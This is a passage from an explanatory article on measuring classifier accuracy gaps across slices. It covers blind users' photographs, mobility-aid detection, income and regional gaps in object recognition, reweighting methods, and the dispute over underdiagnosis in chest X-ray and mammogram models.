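Bad framing seemed to improve accuracy in ORBIT. Contributors started filming close to the object and then moved back, so the badly framed images were often close-ups, in which objects are easier to recognise. Image flaws generally did not reduce accuracy more for disability objects than for other objects.

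CLIP was also 7.1 points more accurate when the options gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when they gave its material ("plastic cup"), although blind people often describe objects by how they feel. Training captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

### Do the gaps persist in newer assistants?

Many blind people now use AI assistants that can describe a picture and answer questions about it. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the underlying models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of packaged products. A description had to get the product, brand and variety right, so "Diet Coke" was wrong for Coke Zero.

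| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blurred, badly framed and rotated | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes on clear photographs, whereas the best classifier in the 2023 test failed on two in five. GPT-4.1 was wrong on a quarter of the photographs with flaws, even though people could identify the product in every one. The results can't show that models have become more sensitive to flaws since 2023, because the tasks differ and Garg and colleagues chose photographs with more obvious flaws.

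Accuracy also depends on what users ask. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that used GPT-4o, and collected 551 uses over two-week periods in late 2024. Of the app's one-sentence descriptions, 91.8% contained no errors. In the team's earlier study of an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions matched what a person would say, though the two studies scored accuracy differently.

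The app did worse when participants asked follow-up questions. It answered 22.2% of them incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. When the question was about text or graphics, 34.6% of answers contained an error, such as a wrong address or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. A blind user may have no way to notice such a mistake. The participants were all experienced users, so beginners might have got worse results.

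The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and current ones may make fewer mistakes. Evaluators have also begun to use video, which is closer to how people use a live assistant. In July, *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test based on videos that visually impaired people had recorded or shared. It described the practical value of these models for blind people as still largely unexplored.

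### Disabled people in the picture

A driverless car needs to detect wheelchair users and people with canes, but the best-known road datasets label them only as pedestrians. An evaluator can't compare their detection rates with those of other pedestrians without adding labels. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed a dataset that separates people using canes, walkers and wheelchairs from other pedestrians. They trained seven standard detectors on 22,248 video frames and tested them on 5,156 others.

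Cane users were the hardest group to identify, and the detectors often confused them with pedestrians who had no mobility aid. This mistake is less dangerous than missing the person altogether, but a car might predict that a cane user will cross the road faster than they can.

The people in the videos were graduate students who did not otherwise use mobility aids. They took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a car park on a single day. The 5,156 test frames come from less than ten minutes of film, so they contain far less information than the same number of separate photographs would. The results show which categories a detector confuses, but not how well it would work for wheelchair users on a busy street.

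Evidence on white canes comes mostly from ORBIT, for which owners filmed their canes as objects. A detector could recognise a cane on a table and still miss one held by a distant pedestrian. Recognising canes in use would also help blind people themselves. *Identifying Crucial Objects in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024) lists wheelchairs, white canes and guide dogs among the things that matter to them on a pavement.

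Few real photographs of wheelchairs are available. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) tests whether classifiers can identify the type of wheelchair a passenger uses, which an automated vehicle would need to know to secure the wheelchair. The test set has 467 photographs in 192 groups of related shots. If a classifier gets either all or none of the photographs in each group right, the margin of error could be as high as 7 percentage points for the whole set, and larger for each type of wheelchair.

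Programs that locate a person's joints have a further problem with prostheses and missing limbs, because the standard datasets are built on the assumption that everyone has all their limbs. ProGait, a collection of 412 video clips, includes labels for prosthetic joints but covers few types of prosthesis. According to *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026), models trained on ProGait can't handle running blades or distinguish a prosthesis from an intact limb.

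A model can also recognise a disabled person and then describe them badly, which a test of how accurately it recognises wheelchairs wouldn't reveal. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) gave 15 models pictures of people, once with a neutral prompt and once with one that mentioned a disability. Mentioning a disability made the descriptions less faithful to the picture, with more speculation and more emphasis on what the person supposedly lacked.

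### Why disability is seldom a slice

Ordinary test sets contain few images of people with any particular disability. If 1% of the people in a test set of 10,000 people use wheelchairs, the set includes 100 wheelchair users, and an accuracy of 80% for them would have a margin of error of 8 points. Dividing them equally among four types of wheelchair would double the margin for each type to 16 points. Many disabilities, such as deafness, often have no visible signs, so annotators can't find more examples by looking through the pictures.

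*WheelPose* (2024) attributes the shortage of training images of disabled people to inaccessible data collection, and uses computer-generated wheelchair users instead. Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets*, reviewed 190 datasets from disabled and older people and found a good range of ages but uneven representation of gender and race. An evaluator would therefore struggle to build a test set for a group such as Black women who use wheelchairs.

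A single "disabled" group would combine people who have little in common, and its accuracy would mostly reflect whichever disability was easiest to find or depict. Computer-generated test images could make this worse. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites research in which image generators disproportionately showed disabled people as wheelchair users. A test set made with such a generator would be a poor measure of accuracy for people with prostheses or white canes.

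Disability labels can also expose medical information, which is one reason to publish them only as totals, as Sony did for FHIBE. Removing names may not be enough, because other details can identify someone. Gurari and colleagues point out that some local libraries keep lists of their blind members, so a photograph of a restaurant menu that reveals the photographer's neighbourhood could help someone identify the photographer. Reviewers removed 7,319 VizWiz questions, mainly to protect privacy, and looked for details as small as a face reflected in a computer screen. They also removed photographs of prescriptions, which are therefore under-represented in the public test set, although a wrong answer about one could be especially harmful.

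## Does a gap between slices show that the classifier is at fault?

A gap shows that a classifier is wrong more often in one slice than in another, but it doesn't show why. The slices may contain different objects, or the labels may describe one slice's objects better than the other's. Evaluators can test some of these explanations, but people still get the wrong answers after a gap has been explained.

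### Different mixes of easy and hard objects

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of photographs of easy objects and 50% of photographs of hard ones, and these rates are the same in two regions. Easy objects make up 80% of the photographs from region A and 20% of those from region B. The overall accuracies are

A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%

B: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%

The 24-point gap comes entirely from the class mix, which is each object class's share of the slice. To remove its effect, the evaluator calculates the accuracy for each class within each region, then averages the results using the same class weights for both regions. If easy and hard objects each count for half, both regions score 70%.

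Usually the class accuracies differ too, and then the result depends on the weights. Suppose accuracy on hard objects is only 40% in region B:

| Class mix used | Region A | Region B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each region's own | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
| Region A's for both | 82% | 80% | 2 points |
| Half easy, half hard | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Region B's for both | 58% | 50% | 8 points |

Region A's mix makes the remaining gap look small because it contains few of the objects on which the regions differ. Region B's mix is the better choice for an evaluator concerned about users there. As with balanced test sets, reweighting makes a score noisier when a few images carry most of the weight.

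Reweighting can also hide a real harm. In the first example, the reweighted scores are equal, but the classifier still fails on 42% of the photographs that people in region B take. The hard objects might be clay stoves and pit latrines, which might be hard only because the developer collected few training photographs of them. People in region A seldom photograph these things, so the shortage would mostly affect region B. Splitting the classes more finely can also hide this harm. If an evaluator uses one class for all stoves, the classifier will do worse on stoves in region B, but that difference may vanish if the evaluator balances gas stoves and clay stoves separately.

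### Why the best possible classifier can have a gap

Some photographs don't contain enough information for anyone to be sure what they show, so an ideal model can only give the true probability of a label given the data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even this model will generally perform differently across groups.

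Suppose the best possible classifier is right on 95% of clear photographs and 60% of blurred ones. If 80% of group A's photographs and 40% of group B's are clear, the classifier's accuracy is 88% for group A and 74% for group B. No classifier could do better for group B without better photographs. A classifier that scored 74% for both groups would have no gap, but it would be 14 points worse than necessary for group A. Equal scores therefore don't prove that a classifier is as accurate as it could be for each group.

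Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several ways in which groups can differ. The examples here are illustrations:

| Difference between the groups | Example | Effect on the best possible model |
|---|---|---|
| The images differ, but a given image means the same in both groups | One group's photographs are blurred more often | Performance differs overall, but not on matching images |
| The same image means different things | A shadow on an X-ray is more often a disease in older people | The model needs to know the group to give the right probability, and error rates can still differ |
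| Prevalence differs | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | True and false positive rates are equal only if the model doesn't use the group |
| Appearance differs | A disease is equally common but looks different | Error rates can differ even if the model knows the group |

When groups differ only in prevalence, any model that doesn't use group membership, even a very bad one, has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. If the developer then makes the model more accurate by adding group membership as an input, a gap in those rates can appear.

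### People and images missing from the data

All of this assumes that the test data represent the people who will use the system. Selection bias, which occurs when some people are more likely than others to be included in the data, can make a harmful model look accurate.

Suppose that in both group A and group B, half of the people with a certain shadow on their chest X-ray are ill. Everyone in group A gets an X-ray, but half of the ill people in group B never reach the hospital. For every 100 people in group B with the shadow, the hospital's data therefore include 25 ill people and 50 healthy ones. A model given the patient's group will learn that the shadow means a 33% chance of illness in group B, when the true figure is 50%. If the test set comes from the same hospital, the 33% estimate will appear correct.

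The evaluator can't detect this error from the hospital's data, so they need to know how patients came to be included. Some kinds of selection do less damage. If people from group B are less likely to be included, whether or not they are ill, the best possible model that takes group as an input still gives the right probabilities. With a limited dataset, though, it may be harder to train a good model for that group.

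### Comparing a slice with similar images

To find out what explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each slice with the whole test set after reweighting the test set to resemble the slice:

unexplained difference = slice's score − weighted score of all images

The weight of an image is the chance that an image with its characteristics comes from the slice. In the first example of easy and hard objects, with equal numbers of photographs from each region, 20% of the easy images and 80% of the hard ones come from region B. Weighting all the images this way gives a score of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Region B's score is also 58%, so the unexplained difference is zero.

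The evaluator can match images on what they show, on their true labels or on the classifier's scores. Matching on scores tests whether a given score, such as 80%, means the same thing in each group. The researchers recommend reporting these comparisons alongside the ordinary slice results, and choosing what to match on based on what is known about how the data arose.

The method was tested on simulated data and US census records, but not on images. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether they had public health insurance. Matching people on the information the model used explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for the income model than for the insurance model. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

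A bad classifier can pass this check. If it fails on every clay stove in both regions, matching on the type of stove leaves no unexplained difference, although better training might have fixed the problem. Photographs also often reveal where they were taken, so if the evaluator matches on everything in the picture, the only images that resemble region B's may be region B's own. The evaluator then compares the slice with itself and finds no difference, however badly the classifier does. Matching on a few recorded properties, such as the object and the amount of blur, avoids this.

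### What counts as a refrigerator?

Dollar Street's labels can make a reasonable answer count as wrong, because they often describe what an object is used for. The label "refrigerator" covers clay pots and cooler boxes as well as electric refrigerators, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas*. Poor homes are more likely to use such substitutes, so these labels can widen the gap in accuracy between richer and poorer homes.

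In *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues measured how often people reject Dollar Street's labels. Their first annotators, in Indonesia, disagreed with the labels of 2,476 photographs, or 18.1% of those they saw. The researchers then showed the disputed photographs to 79 people from six countries. Annotators from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8%. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), an earlier version of the study, lists the most disputed labels, including toilet paper (rejected 88.4% of the time), refrigerators (83.5%) and toothbrushes (79.3%).

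If about half of the first-round rejections were justified, roughly 9% of the labels are doubtful. That is too few to explain the largest income gaps unless the doubtful labels are concentrated among images from poor homes, which they may be.

The judges in the 2019 test by DeVries and colleagues all lived in the United States. The similar rejection rates suggest that using judges from elsewhere might not have changed the results much. But this evidence is indirect, because the 2019 judges assessed the systems' answers, not the labels. Regions are also very large, so a Nigerian annotator may know little about a rural kitchen in Burundi.

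*Culture Affordance Atlas* reports a much higher figure, with an average of 38% of photographs per topic showing an object that doesn't match the label. However, AI models identified most of the objects and decided which ones didn't match, so the figure includes their mistakes too.

Even an accurate label is of little use if the classifier can't give it as an answer. The atlas checked the category lists of seven well-known datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often in its version of Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet's 1,000 categories included eight of them, and GeoDE's 40 included none. A classifier that can answer only with ImageNet's categories will therefore be wrong about most of these objects, however well its developers train it.

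### Texture, darkness and partly hidden objects

Gustafson and colleagues also studied how the photographs differ. For each kind of object, they chose three typical pictures, usually the ones that a standard network classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with these typical pictures and chose from 16 properties, such as colour, shape and background, to describe how each photograph differed.

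Most properties were about equally common at all income levels, but texture was not. Annotators chose it for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. To see which properties went with mistakes, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = (share of misclassified images with the property − share of all images with it) / share of all images with it

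For CLIP, the ratio for texture was 0.88, so unusual texture was 88% more common among its mistakes than among all the images. The ratio was 0.76 for partly hidden objects and 0.73 for objects that looked smaller than usual. In low-income homes, mistakes were most associated with texture (a ratio of 1.7), partly hidden objects and darkness. Other networks had similar weaknesses.

The researchers acknowledge that these associations don't prove that texture causes the mistakes. The comparison is also partly circular because the typical pictures were already easy for one network, so pictures that look different from them are likely to be harder for other networks too.

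Texture can't explain most of the income gap either. CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 25.7 points lower on photographs from low-income homes than on those from high-income homes. Even if CLIP had failed on every low-income photograph with unusual texture, correcting those mistakes would have raised accuracy by only 10.2 points.

The researchers also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture, which gives a better idea of how much texture matters. On low-income photographs with unusual texture, top-5 accuracy was 25.2% for the ordinary network and 29.3% for the other. These photographs are about a tenth of the low-income photographs, so the improvement would raise accuracy across all low-income photographs by only about 0.4 percentage points.

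### Describing what an object is for

*Culture Affordance Atlas* tests whether part of the income gap comes from how the evaluator words the question. A language model described each of 270 objects by its function. A bed, for example, might be described as "an object that provides a place to sleep", which also fits a straw mat. When 21 people from seven countries compared the descriptions with photographs, they judged that the description fitted 90% of the time.

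CLIP then ranked all the photographs by how well they matched each object's name, and again by how well they matched its description. If Dollar Street had 100 photographs of beds, for example, the recall was the share of them that appeared in CLIP's top 100.

Using descriptions instead of names narrowed CLIP's difference in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, it narrowed by 11 points. But CLIP's overall recall fell, so some of the narrowing probably came from worse results for richer homes. CLIP tends to respond to individual nouns instead of the whole sentence. For example, given a description of an object that cleans dishes, it returned images of dishes and cutlery.

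Combining the name with the description worked better. Recall rose markedly for poorer homes and fell slightly for richer ones. The photographs and the model were the same, so the wording must have caused part of the original gap. The gap is still a practical problem for users, because someone searching a photo library will usually type "bed" and not a description of what beds are for.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

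The cause of a gap matters more in medicine, where the label may repeat a doctor's mistake. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays. Among X-rays that show disease, their underdiagnosis rate is the share that the network labelled "no finding", meaning no disease.

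In the largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. The researchers took this as evidence that the networks tended to label these patients healthy, since random errors would have increased both kinds of mistake.

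Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that differences in prevalence could produce the same pattern. They give the share of women with no finding in CheXpert, another of the three collections:

| Age | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

Suppose an X-ray has an appearance that is five times as common in healthy people as in ill ones. For a Black woman over 40, the odds that she is healthy are 5 × 9/91, or a probability of 33%. For one under 40, they are 5 × 21/79, or 57%. A network that can estimate age from the X-ray and uses a 50% threshold will label only the younger woman healthy. Both probabilities are correct, but the network will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in younger women, which is the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari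 and colleagues found.

They had noticed that prevalence affects such comparisons. When they measured how often patients labelled healthy were ill, the disparities tended to favour women over men and younger people over older ones. The network misses a larger share of illnesses in young patients than in older ones, even though a smaller share of the young patients it labels healthy are ill.

The second objection is that the labels may be wrong. A program extracted them from radiologists' reports, and when its "no finding" labels in CheXpert were checked against radiologists' own, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was as low as 0.76 out of 1. The reports may also be wrong more often for some groups. Suppose 50 of 100 patients in a group are ill, but doctors miss 10 of the 50. A perfect classifier would identify all 50 and appear to have raised 10 false alarms, while one that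 copied the doctors' mistakes would get a perfect score. Biased test labels can therefore make a fair classifier show a gap or hide the gap in an unfair one.

This second objection doesn't explain the 2021 results by itself. Missed diagnoses would make a fair classifier seem to raise more false alarms in the affected groups, but the study found fewer. Differences in prevalence fit the results better, and so does the explanation Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues prefer, that the networks learned the doctors' bias and exaggerated it. We can't tell from the published data which of these is right.

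The two explanations require different remedies. If prevalence causes the gap, a developer can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds. If the labels are wrong, Bernhardt and colleagues argue that relabeling the X-rays is the most effective solution and perhaps the only one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already warned against separate thresholds for each group, because the right threshold is hard to estimate for a small group and because racial categories have unclear boundaries. Equalizing the error rates might also require making the network worse for some patients.

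Their results also depended on who was in the data. In the third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, the most underdiagnosed groups were men and people over 80. The institutes' hospital admits people whose illnesses its researchers are studying, so they aren't typical hospital patients. The test set also had only 37 images labelled "no finding" from people over 80.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and a reply to both critiques appeared in the same journal that year. Similar gaps have since appeared in models trained on both images and text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 points in the underdiagnosis rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group has more than 25,000 images,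 so chance can't explain the difference, but age affects prevalence here too.

### Mammograms: what remained after adjustment

Another way to look for causes is to estimate the effect of each attribute while holding the others constant. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, for a network that classifies small areas of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as normal or abnormal. Its overall accuracy was 92.6% on 13,390 areas from 5,404 patients.

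The table gives adjusted odds ratios. The odds of a mistake are the number of mistakes divided by the number of correct answers, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high as in the comparison group.

| Comparison | Mistake | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white patients | Missed abnormality | 0.88 (0.71–1.09) |
| Patients of other races and white patients | Missed abnormality | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) |
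| Distorted tissue and no distortion | Missed abnormality | 2.58 (1.82–3.64) |
| Black and white patients | False alarm | 1.11 (0.91–1.34) |
| Extremely dense and mostly fatty breasts | False alarm | 3.86 (2.49–5.99) |

Race and age had no significant effect on false alarms after adjustment, but breast density had a large one. The network was also much more likely to miss abnormalities where the tissue looked pulled out of shape, finding only 81.0% of them. It missed slightly more abnormalities in white patients than in patients who were neither white nor Black, which was the only racial difference that remained and was only just significant.

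Woo and colleagues report that many differences were highly significant before adjustment but not after. But their unadjusted tests compared 200 resampled versions of the same test set as if each were new evidence, which can make even a trivial difference significant. The network found 93.1% of abnormalities in Black patients and 91.8% in white patients. Based on their intervals, the margin of error on that 1.3-point gap is about 1.8 points, so there was no clear gap to explain.

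The effect of density is better established, but attributing the false alarms to density doesn't make them harmless. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, so they may still get more false alarms even if age has no separate effect. A developer who knows that density is responsible can concentrate on dense tissue instead of collecting more images of young women in general.

Comparing the software with a human reader on the same mammograms also helps to show whether a gap comes from difficult images or a fault in the software. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* did this for 45,602 women and found no notable differences between the AI and human readers in any group. However, 25 of the 29 groups had fewer than 300 positive cases, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

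### Does the cause matter to the people affected?

A wrong answer harms the person who gets it, whatever the cause. If a hospital uses a classifier to decide who sees a doctor first, a sick patient it labels healthy will wait longer, whether the error is due to prevalence, a poor image or a lack of training data. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences for patients could be equally harmful.

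This is a good reason to publish the unadjusted score for every slice. In the first example, the unadjusted 58% is the accuracy that people in region B get, while the reweighted 70% describes a mix of photographs that they don't take. The 58% doesn't become acceptable just because no classifier could do better with the same images. The developer could ask for a second photograph or have a person check the uncertain cases, and a buyer could decide not to use the product there. Pfohl and colleagues similarly say that fairness depends on how people use a model's predictions, not on the model alone.

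The argument is weaker when the labels are wrong. If a classifier calls someone's clay pot a "pot", the test may count that as an error even though the answer is acceptable. When the labels come from biased medical records, the test can count mistakes that harm patients as correct. The unadjusted gap is therefore a good measure of harm to users only if the labels are right and the test images resemble the ones users submit.

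Choosing a remedy still requires finding the cause, but the research literature gives limited guidance on which causes matter most. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of medical studies, found that 38% of the instances of bias described in those studies concerned who was represented in the data, 21% the design of the algorithm and 19% the labels. These percentages measure how often researchers mention each source of bias, not how much of the gaps each one causes.
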